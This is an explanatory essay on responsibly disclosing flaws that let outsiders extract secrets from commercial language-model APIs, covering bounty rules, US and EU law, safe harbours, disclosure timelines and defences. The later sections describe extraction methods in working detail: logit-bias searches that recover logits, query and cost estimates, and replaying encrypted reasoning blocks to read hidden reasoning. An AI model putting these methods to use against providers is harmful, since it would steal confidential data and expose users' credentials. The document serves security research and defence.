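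0DIN's *Weights and Layers Disclosure* has a similar rating, "Severe". 0DIN is a Mozilla bounty programme that buys reports of flaws in other companies' AI models, but it can't authorise anyone to test on those companies' servers.

OpenAI covers this subject in several policies. Its general disclosure page invites reports and refers researchers to the bounty rules for details. In those rules, as they stood on Bugcrowd in November 2025, OpenAI authorised tests that followed them and promised not to take legal action over such tests. It excluded complaints about what its models write. It said it might reward academic research on the disclosure of model weights "in some very limited cases", and asked researchers to email their papers. The 2024 attack fits this description quite well, but any reward is at OpenAI's discretion.

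In March 2026, OpenAI announced a Safety Bug Bounty with a separate category for proprietary information (OpenAI, 2026). It accepts reports of model outputs that reveal proprietary information about reasoning, and of flaws that expose "other OpenAI proprietary information". A model's secret width seems to fit the second description, but reports about hidden reasoning have a clearer route to a reward because OpenAI names reasoning explicitly.

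Rewards for conventional security flaws have risen sharply. In November 2026, OpenAI began to offer a base reward of up to $30,000 for critical flaws in core products, including its API platform, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (2026). An exceptional finding can earn $172,000 with bonuses. Someone who reported a leak of a model's width could earn close to that only if OpenAI accepted the leak as a critical security flaw.

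A researcher may also want public credit through a CVE number, which identifies an entry in the main international catalogue of software flaws. OpenAI (2025) generally assigns these only to flaws in software it distributes, not to flaws on its own servers. If OpenAI closes a leak by changing its API, the researcher's paper may be the only lasting public record of it.

### Rules that fit extraction badly

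Companies wrote most of these rules with ordinary software flaws in mind. OpenAI's bounty rules require a tester who comes across confidential OpenAI data to stop, report it immediately and delete every copy. This rule is easy to follow when a single request returns a private file. But in an extraction attack, no single reply contains the secret, and by the time the researcher can tell the model's width, they have already collected a large share of what the attack can reveal.

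The most natural way to follow the rule is to stop as soon as the singular values show a clear drop. Recovering the matrix of a current model would then require separate approval. Carlini and colleagues stopped at the same point with the GPT-3.5 models.

Anthropic's rules would stop the attack sooner. Its 2025 policy covers technical flaws in its websites and applications, and excludes "red-teaming, adversarial testing of our models". As of May 2026, its public bounty programme on the HackerOne platform covers only infrastructure and code, and excludes problems with what its models write. A flaw in the design of an API might count as infrastructure. But Anthropic also tells testers not to use tools that generate "substantial amounts of traffic" and to exploit a flaw only as far as needed to prove it exists. An attack that takes millions of queries would be hard to reconcile with the traffic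 limit.

Anthropic's other bounty, for model safety, covers only jailbreaks of its Constitutional Classifiers, which are filters that screen conversations for dangerous content. A researcher planning an extraction attack would therefore do better to write to the company first.

Anthropic requires participants to add their HackerOne name to every request so that its engineers can recognise test traffic. A provider that approved an extraction attack could use the same method to tell the researcher's queries from those of a competitor attempting the same attack.

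### Terms of service and the law

A researcher who tests without permission will probably break a contract. *Legal Risks of Adversarial Machine Learning Research* (Siva Kumar, Penney and colleagues, 2020) used rules based on the terms for Google's APIs, which barred users from reverse engineering an API or trying to extract its source code. OpenAI's terms of use at the time of the 2024 attack also barred attempts to discover the "underlying components" of its models, which plainly include a projection matrix. A provider can close the account of a customer who breaks its terms, and it can sue for breach of contract.

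The customer is less likely to have also committed a crime. The main US law against hacking, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, applies to anyone who obtains information from a computer without authorisation or who "exceeds authorized access". Companies can also sue under it. When Siva Kumar and colleagues wrote, US appeals courts disagreed about what the second phrase meant. Four held that users could exceed their access by using it for an improper purpose, such as one that broke the terms of service. Three others held that users exceeded their access only if they got past a technical barrier.

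Siva Kumar and colleagues applied both readings to model stealing and found no violation on the narrow one, because the attacker sends permitted queries and draws conclusions from the replies. They considered a violation possible on the broad reading, since a court might treat the attack as reverse engineering. They thought the part of the law that punishes damage to computers was unlikely to apply, because stealing a model this way leaves the provider's system intact.

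The Supreme Court largely settled the disagreement in 2021, in *Van Buren v. United States*. A police officer had looked up a licence plate in a police database for money. The court ruled by six to three that he hadn't exceeded his authorised access, because he was entitled to use the database, whatever his purpose. On this reading, people break the law when they enter parts of a system that are closed to them. A customer who collects logprobs that the API offers to everyone who uses it doesn't seem to do that.

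The ruling leaves some risk. The court did not decide whether a contract can close off part of a system or only technical barriers can. A researcher who opens a new account to continue testing after the provider has blocked the first would also be in a weaker position. The ruling also doesn't affect contract claims. In 2022, hiQ, a company that collected data from public LinkedIn profiles, won an appeal about the hacking law, but a lower court later found that it had broken LinkedIn's terms.

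Since 2022, federal prosecutors have had a policy of not charging people under the hacking law for good-faith security research. Ilona Cohen, the chief legal and policy officer at HackerOne, told CyberScoop that the policy had reassured security researchers but didn't necessarily apply to all AI research. An extraction attack has a better claim to be security research than a study of bias does, because it tests whether a system protects confidential information. The policy doesn't stop companies from suing, though, and a civil suit is the more realistic danger for a university researcher.

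Trade-secret law is harder to apply. A company can protect information as a trade secret only while it stays secret, and Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues point out in *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* (2025) that the owner of a leaked model may lose this protection. US federal law forbids acquiring a secret by "improper means" but expressly excludes reverse engineering from that term. European Union law also allows people to study a publicly available product unless they have a valid legal duty not to. A provider could argue that its terms of service create such a duty.

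The number of queries might matter too. In *Compulife v. Newman*, the defendants used a program to collect millions of insurance quotes from a public website. A US appeals court held in 2020 that taking this many could be improper even though anyone could look up a single quote. Model extraction is similar in that individually harmless replies reveal something valuable in bulk. Under trade-secret law, a researcher who has the provider's consent is therefore much safer than one who has only been careful.

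The Digital Millennium Copyright Act also forbids people to get around technical measures that control access to copyrighted works, including software. Every three years, the Librarian of Congress can grant exemptions on the advice of the US Copyright Office. In the round that ended in October 2024, researchers and HackerOne supported an exemption for testing the trustworthiness of generative AI.

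The Copyright Office advised against the exemption, and the Librarian followed the advice. The Office accepted that the research was important but found that the obstacles researchers described came mainly from providers' terms and account suspensions, which an exemption wouldn't change. The decision therefore didn't make AI research illegal. It probably matters little for the 2024 attack, which used two documented API settings and didn't bypass any access control. It could matter more for someone who had to bypass one to reach hidden data.

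Siva Kumar and colleagues argued that strict terms mostly deter honest researchers, who may give up their plans after reading them, while a determined thief ignores them. If providers couldn't rely on their terms, they would have more reason to build technical defences. The argument is stronger for a leak that a provider can close by changing its API than for distillation, where the provider may have little protection besides its terms.

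### Safe harbours

Some researchers have asked providers to remove the legal risk. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), by Shayne Longpre and colleagues, proposed two voluntary promises. Under a legal safe harbour, a provider wouldn't sue people who test in good faith and follow its disclosure rules. Under a technical safe harbour, it wouldn't suspend their accounts for this testing. Several hundred people signed an open letter in support.

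Longpre and colleagues kept the promises separate because a provider can suspend a researcher's account without suing, which can end a study halfway through. They also worried that providers would favour researchers they already knew, and suggested letting an independent body, such as a university, vouch for applicants. This would help a researcher who has found an extraction attack but doesn't know anyone at OpenAI.

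*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposes a standard form for reporting AI flaws, disclosure programmes with broad scope and legal protection, and a central body to pass reports to every company that a flaw affects. The 2024 leak would have been a suitable case for such a body, because OpenAI and Google both had the same weakness.

Legal promises to researchers have become fairly common among companies whose policies mention AI flaws. Piao and colleagues found a safe-harbour clause in 67% of those policies and in 18% of the others. In January 2026, HackerOne introduced a standard version for AI research that its customers can adopt. According to Help Net Security's *HackerOne extends Safe Harbor protections to AI testing* (2026), a company that adopts it agrees not to take legal action over good-faith research, to waive some of its restrictive terms, and to support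 researchers if someone else pursues claims against them over authorised work.

These commitments meet most of the request for a legal safe harbour, but they don't include keeping a researcher's account open. They also cover only systems the company owns or controls, so a researcher who finds the same leak at two providers needs protection from both.

Anthropic's own safe harbour protects researchers who, in the company's "sole determination", act in good faith. HackerOne's record of the company's May 2026 policy has an empty entry for the new AI standard, which suggests that Anthropic hadn't adopted it by then. OpenAI promised in its Bugcrowd rules to protect both research on "model issues" and conventional security work. That promise is broader, but it also depends on researchers following rules that don't specify how far an extraction attack may go.

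A researcher who relies on a general safe-harbour clause learns whether it applies only after the test, when the company decides if the work was in good faith. Carlini and colleagues knew they had permission before they tested. When an attack takes a provider's own secrets, that difference justifies asking first, even where a safe harbour exists.

### The dispute over live tests

Oliynyk and colleagues, who reviewed attacks that copy the behaviour of image classifiers, doubt that researchers should test attacks on commercial models at all, for four reasons. A successful attack may harm the owner's intellectual property even if its purpose is scientific. The provider may change the model during the experiment, so that nobody can repeat it. Limits on queries may force researchers to alter the attack. And without access to the original model, they may be unable to measure how good their copy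 is.

Even so, Oliynyk and colleagues strongly recommend live tests, provided the model stays the same throughout. Real attackers face these conditions, and people who design defences need to know how dangerous an attack is in practice. An attack that works only in a laboratory may not justify removing a feature that customers use.

OpenAI's cooperation dealt with two of the objections in 2024, because the company had consented to the extraction and could check the results against the real models. The live tests also showed things that no experiment on LLaMA could have, such as the billed overhead on gpt-3.5-turbo and the API's inconsistent answers.

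But most of the proof came from open models, and anyone can repeat those tests. A live test mainly has to show that a particular API leaks enough information for the attack to work, and how much it costs. Researchers can do that on a model the provider is about to retire, or by measuring only the width of a current one.

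## Reporting to the providers and setting a publication date

Researchers who have shown that an API leaks information have to report the flaw to the provider and decide how long to wait before publishing. The reporting of the 2024 attack on the last layer largely followed the custom of coordinated disclosure. In May 2026, however, OpenAI and Anthropic rejected the first report of a flaw in how they hide their models' reasoning. OpenAI was still blocking ways to access that reasoning five months later.

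### The last-layer attack

Carlini and colleagues had the idea for their attack in 2020 but saw no interesting use for it. In October 2023 they realised that it would work on the APIs of production models such as ChatGPT. They built a proof of concept in November, notified the providers in December and waited the customary 90 days. Google then changed its API, OpenAI did the same on 3 March 2024, and the paper came out on 11 March.

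The 90-day period had ended by the time OpenAI acted, so if the researchers counted the days exactly, they must have sent the notices by 4 December. The providers therefore heard about the attack within about five weeks of the first working version. The three years before that were hardly a delay in reporting, since the researchers had only an idea and no service it clearly applied to.

Neither company seems to have acted much before the deadline. They may have needed the time, since the change took a feature away from customers, or acted only because publication was near. OpenAI made its change eight days before publication, which gave the researchers enough time to check that the new limits worked.

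### Hidden reasoning in 2026

A provider that hides a model's reasoning still needs it when the customer sends the next message. To avoid storing it, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google send the reasoning to the customer's program as an encrypted block, which the program returns with its next request.

In May 2026 the cryptographer Matthew Green tested these blocks from OpenAI and Anthropic over a weekend. He reported in *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning* (Green, 2026) that he couldn't read or alter a block, but that both companies accepted old blocks in new conversations, even in a different customer's account. In one test, a number that a model had reasoned about in one account appeared in an answer in another. He inferred that each company probably used a single key for all its customers. He also found that the length of the hidden reasoning, or the time a reply takes, can reveal a secret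 that a developer has told the model to keep.

Green reported both findings through the companies' bounty programmes. OpenAI replied that it couldn't reproduce what he had reported, and by the time he sent his scripts it was too late. Anthropic saw no security implications, though it said it might warn developers in its documentation. Green thought Anthropic's decision was reasonable and took the two replies as permission to publish. He published *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning* on 29 May, partly, he wrote, so that someone else could try to do more with the flaw.

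Another group soon did. Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues (2026), in *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs*, showed that an attacker could use a provider's weaker models to read the reasoning of its stronger ones. Their tests succeeded at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in early July. The researchers also collected 6,708 transcripts that developers had posted online with the encrypted blocks still in them. They recovered 62 API keys, 33 passwords and other private data from real users' sessions, so the flaw exposed customers as well as the providers' own secrets.

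Panfilov and colleagues gave the providers full technical details before publication. Every provider acknowledged the report, and the same attacks then stopped working. The paper is dated 10 August.

By then other people had been using the flaw for weeks. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, from 30 September, dated the earliest activity to the first week of July. On 24 and 25 July OpenAI logged 16,000 suspicious requests from 4,000 users, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026). The number of suspicious users had reached 15,000 by 28 July, when OpenAI said it had fully disrupted the campaign. It linked a core group to Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, but published no technical evidence for this. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* says Anthropic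 has accused Moonshot of replaying Claude's reasoning in much the same way.

The campaign began about five weeks after Green's post. The operators may have taken the idea from him or found it themselves. Some of the first, low-volume activity may have come from Panfilov and colleagues, who were testing at the same time, but the later spikes from thousands of accounts are very unlikely to have been theirs. Green had privately warned OpenAI and Anthropic before he published his post. He advised them to stop blocks from working in other sessions or accounts, although he couldn't say what harm might follow. If OpenAI had done this in June, the operators couldn't have moved reasoning between conversations in July.

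The companies' reviewers have a defence, because Green had demonstrated an odd property of the system but no serious damage, and he told his readers to keep their expectations low. But his failure to extract a well-guarded secret was weak evidence that nobody could, since he was a cryptographer working over a free weekend and, by his own account, no expert in jailbreaks.

After OpenAI's fixes in August, there was still another way to extract hidden reasoning. OpenAI's API can shorten a long conversation by having a model compress it into an encrypted item, a process OpenAI calls compaction. Xint, a company that uses AI to look for security flaws, found that such an item could carry hidden reasoning past the new checks, and that older models would then reveal it. According to Infosecurity Magazine, Xint discovered this in August, and OpenAI fixed it on 23 October and paid a $6,000 reward.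 Xint published its account on 26 October.

The August fixes had stopped customers from replaying reasoning into other models, the method Panfilov and colleagues had used. The new check didn't catch compaction, because compaction ran on the same model that had produced the reasoning. OpenAI's developer page *Compaction* describes the encrypted item as carrying forward earlier reasoning, so a list of every feature that handles encrypted reasoning would have included compaction.

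### Whom to notify

A flaw in one company's API often exists in its competitors' APIs too. Most language models end in the matrix multiplication that the last-layer attack exploits, and three large providers had the same weakness in their reasoning blocks. Carlini and colleagues notified every service they knew to be vulnerable. They also notified several popular services that weren't vulnerable, because variants of the attack might work there. Anthropic, for example, wasn't vulnerable because it didn't offer a logit bias, and such a company needs to know about the risk before it adds one.

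Green tested two providers and reported to both. Panfilov and colleagues also tested Google's models and found them the most permissive, since every Gemini model they tested accepted reasoning from every other. Researchers who can't test a provider's product can still warn the provider that its product has the same design.

Telling many AI companies about an extraction attack carries a risk that is less common with ordinary software flaws. A company that receives the details could use them to learn a competitor's secrets before the competitor has a fix. Researchers can reduce this risk by sending every company the method and the results on open models, but sending extracted values only to the company that owns the model they came from. Some risk remains because the other companies need the method to check their own APIs.

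Some of the people who need to act don't develop models. Panfilov and colleagues also notified Microsoft and Hugging Face, a site where people share models and datasets. The transcripts with hidden passwords came from Hugging Face and GitHub, which Microsoft owns. Microsoft also sells access to OpenAI's models through its own cloud service, and a fix to OpenAI's API may not protect those customers. Tom's Hardware reported that, at the end of September, OpenAI still had to make sure that models hosted by its partners had the same protections as those it hosted itself.

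The maker of a faulty component may also need a separate report. In July 2026 the security company Hacktron got into OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts, starting from OpenAI's community forum. Hacktron's *Hacking OpenAI* (2026) describes reporting the problem to both OpenAI and Discourse, which makes the forum software. OpenAI fixed its part of the problem in about 14 hours. Discourse prepared a fix within days and published an advisory for everyone else who runs the software.

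Researchers shouldn't rely on the first provider to warn the others. OpenAI shared its findings about the July campaign with government channels and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body set up by large AI developers. But OpenAI decided what to share and when, and a small provider outside the Forum might have heard nothing.

Two companies may also judge the same flaw differently. In early 2023, a security blogger told OpenAI and Microsoft about a way to steal private data from their chatbots. Microsoft applied a fix that May, while OpenAI showed little interest in one, according to Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*. The researcher can then cite one company's fix to the other as evidence that the flaw is serious.

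### What to send

OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025), which covers reporting flaws in other companies' software, offers a useful template for a report. Under the policy, OpenAI's reports typically include a summary of the impact, the affected versions, and steps to reproduce the flaw or a proof of concept. A security engineer who didn't find the flaw reviews each report before it goes out. A hosted model can change without notice, so a report on one should also give the model's exact name and the time of each test.

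Green found that a replayed block usually had no visible effect on the models, so reviewers who try an example once may see nothing and wrongly conclude that the flaw doesn't exist. Researchers should therefore report how many times they tried the attack and how often it worked.

Panfilov and colleagues compared the length of each recovered trace with the number of reasoning tokens the provider had billed, using 120 programming problems per model. The median ratio was 1.00 at all three providers, and between 82% and 89% of traces came within 5% of the billed count.

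But a matching length doesn't prove the wording is genuine, and language models are good at inventing text that looks like a leak. In May 2025 a researcher known as requilence told OpenAI that its service was showing users replies meant for other people. The researcher had submitted long audio files for transcription and received unrelated text in several languages, including a detailed financial analysis of an obscure company in Kazakhstan.

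OpenAI later explained that the files had exceeded a limit, so its software had passed the model an empty request. The model then made up a reply, starting from a random token. The researcher checked the financial figures again, found that most were suspiciously round and didn't match public records, and apologised for the mistake. Someone with no stake in the discovery might have made this check before the report went out.

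Reviewers can also make the opposite mistake and reject a report of a real flaw. In *URGENT*, Uzonyi (2026) describes receiving what looked like a stranger's medical information from ChatGPT. Reviewers closed the report as not reproducible, then reopened it after a wider internal review confirmed a technical flaw that occurred only in narrow conditions. OpenAI fixed the flaw, gave the report the highest priority rating and paid $2,000. It didn't confirm that the information belonged to a real user, although Uzonyi's abstract claims that it did. Uzonyi recommends that companies check such reports against their own records before rejecting them, which would have helped in both cases.

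This confusion hardly arises with the last-layer attack, because made-up output can't produce a sharp drop in thousands of singular values. With a recovered reasoning trace, only the provider can decrypt the original block and compare the two texts. The report should therefore include some encrypted blocks from the researcher's own test sessions and the text recovered from them.

A good report explains the cause of the flaw as well as the route the researcher found. It can also list other features that handle the same secret and ask to retest after the fix. Such a report might have led OpenAI to examine compaction in August, though Xint's route was different enough that nobody can be sure.

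### How long to wait

The intervals between private report and publication varied widely:

| Case | Secret exposed | Reported | Response | Fix | Published | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last layer (Carlini and colleagues) | Width of five models, last layer of two | December 2023 | OpenAI confirmed the results | Google after 90 days, OpenAI on 3 March 2024 | 11 March 2024 | None reported |
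| Transcription (requilence) | None: the model invented the text | 29 May 2025 | Automated reply, then an explanation on 16 July | In place by 16 July 2025 | 15 July 2025 | None: reported outside the bounty programme |
| Replayed blocks (Green) | Fragments of hidden reasoning | May 2026 | OpenAI couldn't reproduce it, Anthropic saw no security implications | None at the time | 29 May 2026 | None |
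| Reasoning traces (Panfilov and colleagues) | Hidden reasoning, users' passwords and keys | July or early August 2026 | All providers acknowledged it | By 10 August 2026 | 10 August 2026 | None reported |
| Compaction (Xint) | Hidden reasoning | Found in August 2026 | OpenAI confirmed it | 23 October 2026 | 26 October 2026 | $6,000 |

Panfilov and colleagues gave the providers at most about six weeks' notice before publication, and possibly much less. CyberScoop dates an outside report of a similar flaw to August. If Panfilov and colleagues made that report, OpenAI had at most nine days before publication. OpenAI took longer to fix the flaw Xint found, but even if Xint reported it on 1 August, the fix came within 83 days.

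A provider can sometimes repair a hosted service very quickly, as OpenAI did for Hacktron. The time it needs depends more on what the fix breaks than on installing it. Customers had built products that used logprobs and logit bias, so 90 days was a reasonable period for the last-layer attack. Few honest customers need to use a stranger's reasoning block, so a provider could prevent that almost at once. Preventing customers from moving their reasoning between models is harder, because this lets them switch models in the middle of a conversation.

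The right disclosure period also depends on who is at risk. Panfilov and colleagues found passwords in public transcripts, and the people who had posted the transcripts needed to know so they could change the passwords and delete the blocks. This justified a short disclosure period. Customers can do nothing about a leak of a model's width. If someone is already exploiting such a leak, the provider should fix it quickly, but the researcher has no reason to publish sooner.

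A long wait increases the chance that someone else will publish first. Finlayson and colleagues, for example, had found the same leak as Carlini and colleagues and didn't have to wait for the date that Carlini's team had set. Researchers should therefore agree with the provider in advance on what to do if the flaw becomes public early.

When several providers share a flaw, they need a common date for fixing it. If one company removes a feature without explanation, attentive customers can infer the flaw and test for it at competitors that haven't acted yet. Google and OpenAI made their changes close together in 2024, and the full description of the attack came out only after both had finished.

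The provider may also mention a flaw publicly before the researcher does. According to Tom's Hardware, OpenAI confirmed in its post of 30 September that outside researchers had found flaws involving compaction. If these included Xint's discovery, OpenAI publicly identified the affected feature 23 days before it finished the fix. On 8 October, Xint published a separate flaw in compaction that allowed nearly free use of OpenAI's models. Neither announcement described how to extract reasoning, but both drew attention to the feature. An agreement on timing should cover what the company and the researcher may each say before the fix, as well as the date of the full account.

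### Rules that require silence

Rewards are a minor reason to report flaws like these. Panfilov and colleagues estimated that decoding 10,000 reasoning traces would cost about $720, and a competitor might value such training data at far more than the $6,000 that Xint received. Academic researchers mostly want to publish, so they would lose more by promising silence than they would gain from a small reward.

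In November 2025, OpenAI's bounty rules on Bugcrowd, the platform that hosts the programme, required researchers to keep the details of a flaw confidential until OpenAI's security team authorised their release. The team "aims to provide authorization within 90 days" of receiving a report.

Unlike Project Zero's 90-day deadline, the 90 days here are only a target for OpenAI, and a researcher who hears nothing has to remain silent.

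requilence avoided the bounty programme because of its confidentiality terms, which the researcher described as permanent, and emailed OpenAI instead. The November rules don't go quite that far, since they provide for release, but they set no date on which the duty ends. In a discussion on the forum Hacker News, one commenter replied that such terms are fairly standard and that people who dislike them can publish independently, as requilence had done. That is a fair answer for someone who doesn't mind losing the reward. It is less satisfactory for someone who also wants OpenAI's promise of legal protection, which depends on following its rules.

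In Uzonyi's case, OpenAI had fixed the flaw and paid the reward but still hadn't approved publication, because it was finishing its own analysis. It allowed him to say only that he had submitted a report and received an award. The full account now appears on Bugcrowd's page of disclosed reports, so OpenAI presumably agreed later.

OpenAI keeps much more freedom for itself when it finds flaws in other companies' software. Its outbound policy usually requires the vendor's consent before publication, but it sets no fixed timeline. OpenAI may also publish without consent if someone is exploiting the flaw, if the vendor doesn't answer or seems unlikely to act, or if there is serious disagreement about the flaw's severity. OpenAI generally won't take part in other companies' bounty programmes, so it avoids their confidentiality terms.

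OpenAI's own policy would have allowed it to publish the replay flaw if it had discovered the flaw at Anthropic and received the same answer as Green. Researchers who report to OpenAI under the bounty rules don't have that right.

Some difference between the two policies is defensible. The outbound policy mostly concerns software that other people install, and those people may need a public warning to protect themselves. A flaw that reveals only a provider's own secrets creates no such need. OpenAI may also doubt that every bounty hunter can judge whether a company has been slow or negligent. These reasons justify delaying publication, but not indefinitely. If OpenAI let researchers publish after 90 days unless it gave a specific reason to wait, it would still have time to fix nearly every flaw described here.

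Researchers can sometimes negotiate their own terms, as Carlini and colleagues did in a disclosure agreement with OpenAI. The email address OpenAI gives for research papers may be a good place to start. Researchers should propose a publication date in their first message and present it as information, without tying it to a payment, because OpenAI requires reports to be unconditional and denies legal protection to anyone who makes threats.

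### When a provider refuses or does not answer

A rejection may mean only that the reviewer lacked evidence. The researcher should ask for the reason and send whatever is missing, as Green tried to do with his scripts. Including that evidence from the start is better, since a reviewer who has closed a report may not look at it again. Uzonyi filed further reports after the first rejection, and OpenAI eventually reopened the case.

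If nobody answers, trying a second channel may work better than sending another email. Hacktron filed its report through Bugcrowd and also messaged friends at OpenAI. Someone without friends there can turn to a coordinator such as the CERT Coordination Center. In its outbound policy, OpenAI reserves the right to inform such coordination centres, as well as CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, without a vendor's consent.

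A researcher who still hears nothing can announce that a flaw exists without explaining how to exploit it. For example, requilence received an automated reply on 29 May 2025, wrote again on 10 June and posted a public warning on 15 July, 47 days after the automated reply. The warning contained no instructions for reproducing the problem. OpenAI's security team answered the next morning, and the fix was already in place.

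The warning got a response, but its claim that OpenAI was leaking users' conversations was wrong. OpenAI could have prevented this mistake with a short explanation in June. Researchers who plan a public warning should report only what they have observed. Here, requilence had seen text unrelated to the audio and didn't know where that text came from.

Green's decision to publish was reasonable, because a company that sees no security flaw has little ground for demanding secrecy. Under OpenAI's rules, though, rejecting a report doesn't clearly authorise publication. A researcher can remove the doubt by replying that, since the company doesn't consider the finding a vulnerability, they will publish on a given date unless it objects.

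The decision is harder when researchers suspect a flaw is worse than they can prove. Green remained convinced that someone could get the models to reveal more. He could have asked a jailbreak specialist to try in private, and the providers might then have received a stronger report before he published his post. But he may not have known whom to ask, and Panfilov and colleagues took up the problem because they had read the post. A researcher in that position could at least give the provider a few more weeks and state plainly the worst the flaw might allow.

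## Closing the leak in the API

A provider can close the leak by restricting logprobs and logit bias, the two API settings that the 2024 attack combined, or by changing the numbers the model produces. Every defence makes the API less useful to honest customers or uses more of the provider's computing power.

### Restricting the two settings

A provider can remove logit bias. All the attacks that Carlini and colleagues describe need it, and Finlayson and colleagues knew of no way to recover full lists of logits without it. Rougher ways of estimating the model's width, such as the one Ellis and colleagues published, would still work.

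Customers use logit bias to keep a model's output in a required format and to ban unwanted words. Some researchers also use it to imitate fine-tuning (further training on a customer's own data) by shifting the model's scores as it generates text.

A list of banned tokens would preserve some of these uses. Customers could still stop a model from writing certain words, but they couldn't raise a token's score or lower it slightly. Carlini and colleagues say this would prevent their attack. But if the API also returns logprobs, the list needs a length limit. A customer who could ban all but five tokens would see the logprobs of those five, and the differences between them equal the differences between the logits. With at most 300 bans, a customer could do this for only about the 300 most likely tokens for each prompt, too few to reveal a width in the thousands.

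Google and OpenAI chose a milder restriction in 2024. According to Carlini and colleagues, both companies limited customers' ability to use logprobs and logit bias in the same query. Customers can still use each feature separately, so the change affects only those who need both at once. OpenAI had similarly stopped customers in 2023 from combining logprobs with "echo", a setting that repeats the prompt in the reply.

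An API can enforce such a rule by rejecting the query. It can also calculate logprobs before applying the bias, so that a promoted token never appears in the list. A commenter in the OpenAI developer forum thread *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?* suspected that OpenAI calculates its logprobs separately to hide information, but gave no proof.

### Extraction without logprobs

Extraction was still possible after the 2024 restriction because an attacker can measure logits by watching which token the model picks. Suppose the toy model's API returns only the next word, and the attacker sets the temperature to zero so that the model always picks the most likely token, which is harbour. The attacker then looks for the smallest bias on fog that changes the answer. Biases of 50, 25, 12.5 and 6.25 all produce fog, but 3.125 produces harbour, so fog's logit is between 3.125 and 6.25 below harbour's.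 Each further query halves this range, closing in on the true gap of 4.

A faster version puts a bias on many tokens at once. If the model picks token k, then k's biased score must be at least as high as every other token's, so one answer gives hundreds of inequalities. The best version chooses the biases so that every token has a roughly equal chance of being picked, which makes each answer as informative as possible.

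Carlini and colleagues measured how many queries each method needs per logit and how many bits of the result are correct. The last column applies their figures to a model with a width of 4,096, for which an attack needs about 4,096² logits.

| Method | Bits of precision | Queries per logit | Queries to find the width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit bias with five logprobs | 23.0 | 0.25 | 4.2 million |
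| Bias of −1 with one logprob | 6.1 | 1.0 | 17 million |
| No logprobs, one token at a time | 7.2 | 10.0 | 168 million |
| No logprobs, many tokens at once | 15.7 | 5.4 | 91 million |
| No logprobs, balanced biases | 18.0 | 3.7 | 62 million |

The best method without logprobs takes about 15 times as many queries as the original attack, though Carlini and colleagues round the difference to ten times. Finlayson and colleagues' 2024 cost estimates for gpt-3.5-turbo imply a price of about $5 per million queries, so the minimum cost of finding this width rises from $21 to about $310. Carlini and colleagues spent $200 and $800 on the two GPT-3.5 widths. Fifteen times as much would be $3,000 and $12,000, which a competing company could easily afford.

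The real cost may be higher. The researchers used only the method with five logprobs on OpenAI's models. A search without logprobs depends on finding the exact point where one token overtakes another, and OpenAI's API sometimes gave slightly different results for the same query.

The second row of the table covers a much tighter restriction, in which customers see only the top token's logprob and can only lower a token's logit by 1 or leave it alone. In the toy model, lowering fog raises harbour's probability from 83.1% to 83.9%. The size of the change reveals fog's original probability:

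p(fog) = (1 − 0.831/0.839) / (1 − 1/e) ≈ 1.5%

Most tokens in a real vocabulary are far less likely than this, so the change is tiny and rounding errors hide much of it. That explains the low precision, and an attacker may have to repeat queries to make up for it.

Attackers can't improve much on 3.7 queries per logit by searching more cleverly. With 300 biased tokens, each answer carries at most log₂(300) ≈ 8.2 bits of information. Carlini and colleagues calculate from this that any method without logprobs needs at least about three queries per logit for 18 bits of precision. But they assume the logits are independent, and in a real model they aren't.

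### When the attacker already knows the output space

Finlayson and colleagues objected that OpenAI seemed to be relying on extraction being inefficient without logprobs, and that this protection weakens after the first extraction. Every list of logits from a model with a width of 4,096 is a weighted sum of the same set of 4,096 independent lists. An attacker who already has such a set can measure 4,096 logits for a new prompt, solve for the weights and calculate the logits for the rest of the vocabulary.

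In the toy model, suppose the attacker has the full lists for prompts A and B, (5, 3, 2, 1) and (5, 4, 1, 3), and measures only harbour and sunset for prompt C, getting 0 and −1. The only weights that fit are 1 for A and −1 for B. The attacker can therefore calculate bay as 2 − 1 = 1 and fog as 1 − 3 = −2 without another query.

With this shortcut, the number of queries needed for each new list grows with the model's width instead of its vocabulary size. For a vocabulary of 100,000 and 3.7 queries per logit, a full list takes about 370,000 queries without the shortcut and about 15,000 with it.

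The first collection remains expensive because the set of possible outputs depends on every row of the projection matrix. The attacker has to measure every token on at least 4,096 prompts, which means collecting about 410 million logits with 1.5 billion queries. At $5 per million queries, this costs roughly $7,600, compared with $512 when customers could combine the two settings. Finlayson and colleagues give $16,384 for the older method of searching one token at a time, but they seem to have used a base-10 logarithm where repeated halving requires base 2. The corrected figure is about $54,000.

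However, only one person has to pay this, and they can then publish the result for everyone else. The result stays valid until the provider changes the last layer, for example by fine-tuning the whole model.

The objection matters little for keeping the width secret, because anyone who has completed the first collection already knows the width. It matters more for attacks that need many full lists of logits, such as training a close imitation of the model or reconstructing a hidden prompt from its outputs. Finlayson and colleagues considered these attacks known threats that their method only makes cheaper, and concluded that providers didn't need to change their APIs.

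### Rate limits and detection

A provider can also leave both settings available but limit how often a customer can use them on one prompt. To find the model's width, which is the number of values in its hidden state, an attacker needs more logits per prompt than that number. If each query reveals five logits, a cap of 800 queries per prompt limits the attacker to 4,000 logits, too few to measure a model wider than 4,000.

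Carlini and colleagues point out several drawbacks. The provider can't base the cap on the model's real width, because the cap would then reveal that width. It also has to keep a record of every customer's queries. To stop an attacker from spreading the work over many accounts, it has to compare queries across customers, which creates a privacy risk. The concern about multiple accounts is realistic, since OpenAI linked thousands of users to the July 2026 campaign to extract hidden reasoning.

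A daily cap per account is simpler. In *Get logprobs at output token level*, a thread on Google's developer forum, one user reported reaching the daily limit on requests with logprobs after three calls and called the feature unusable. A cap that low would stop anyone from sending millions of queries through one account, but it would also prevent most legitimate uses.

Providers could also look for suspicious patterns, such as the same short prompt arriving thousands of times with different biases. Ordinary customers would lose nothing unless the system flagged them by mistake. But attackers have often evaded similar detectors for other attacks on machine-learning models, and Carlini and colleagues think a reliable one would have to improve on existing methods.

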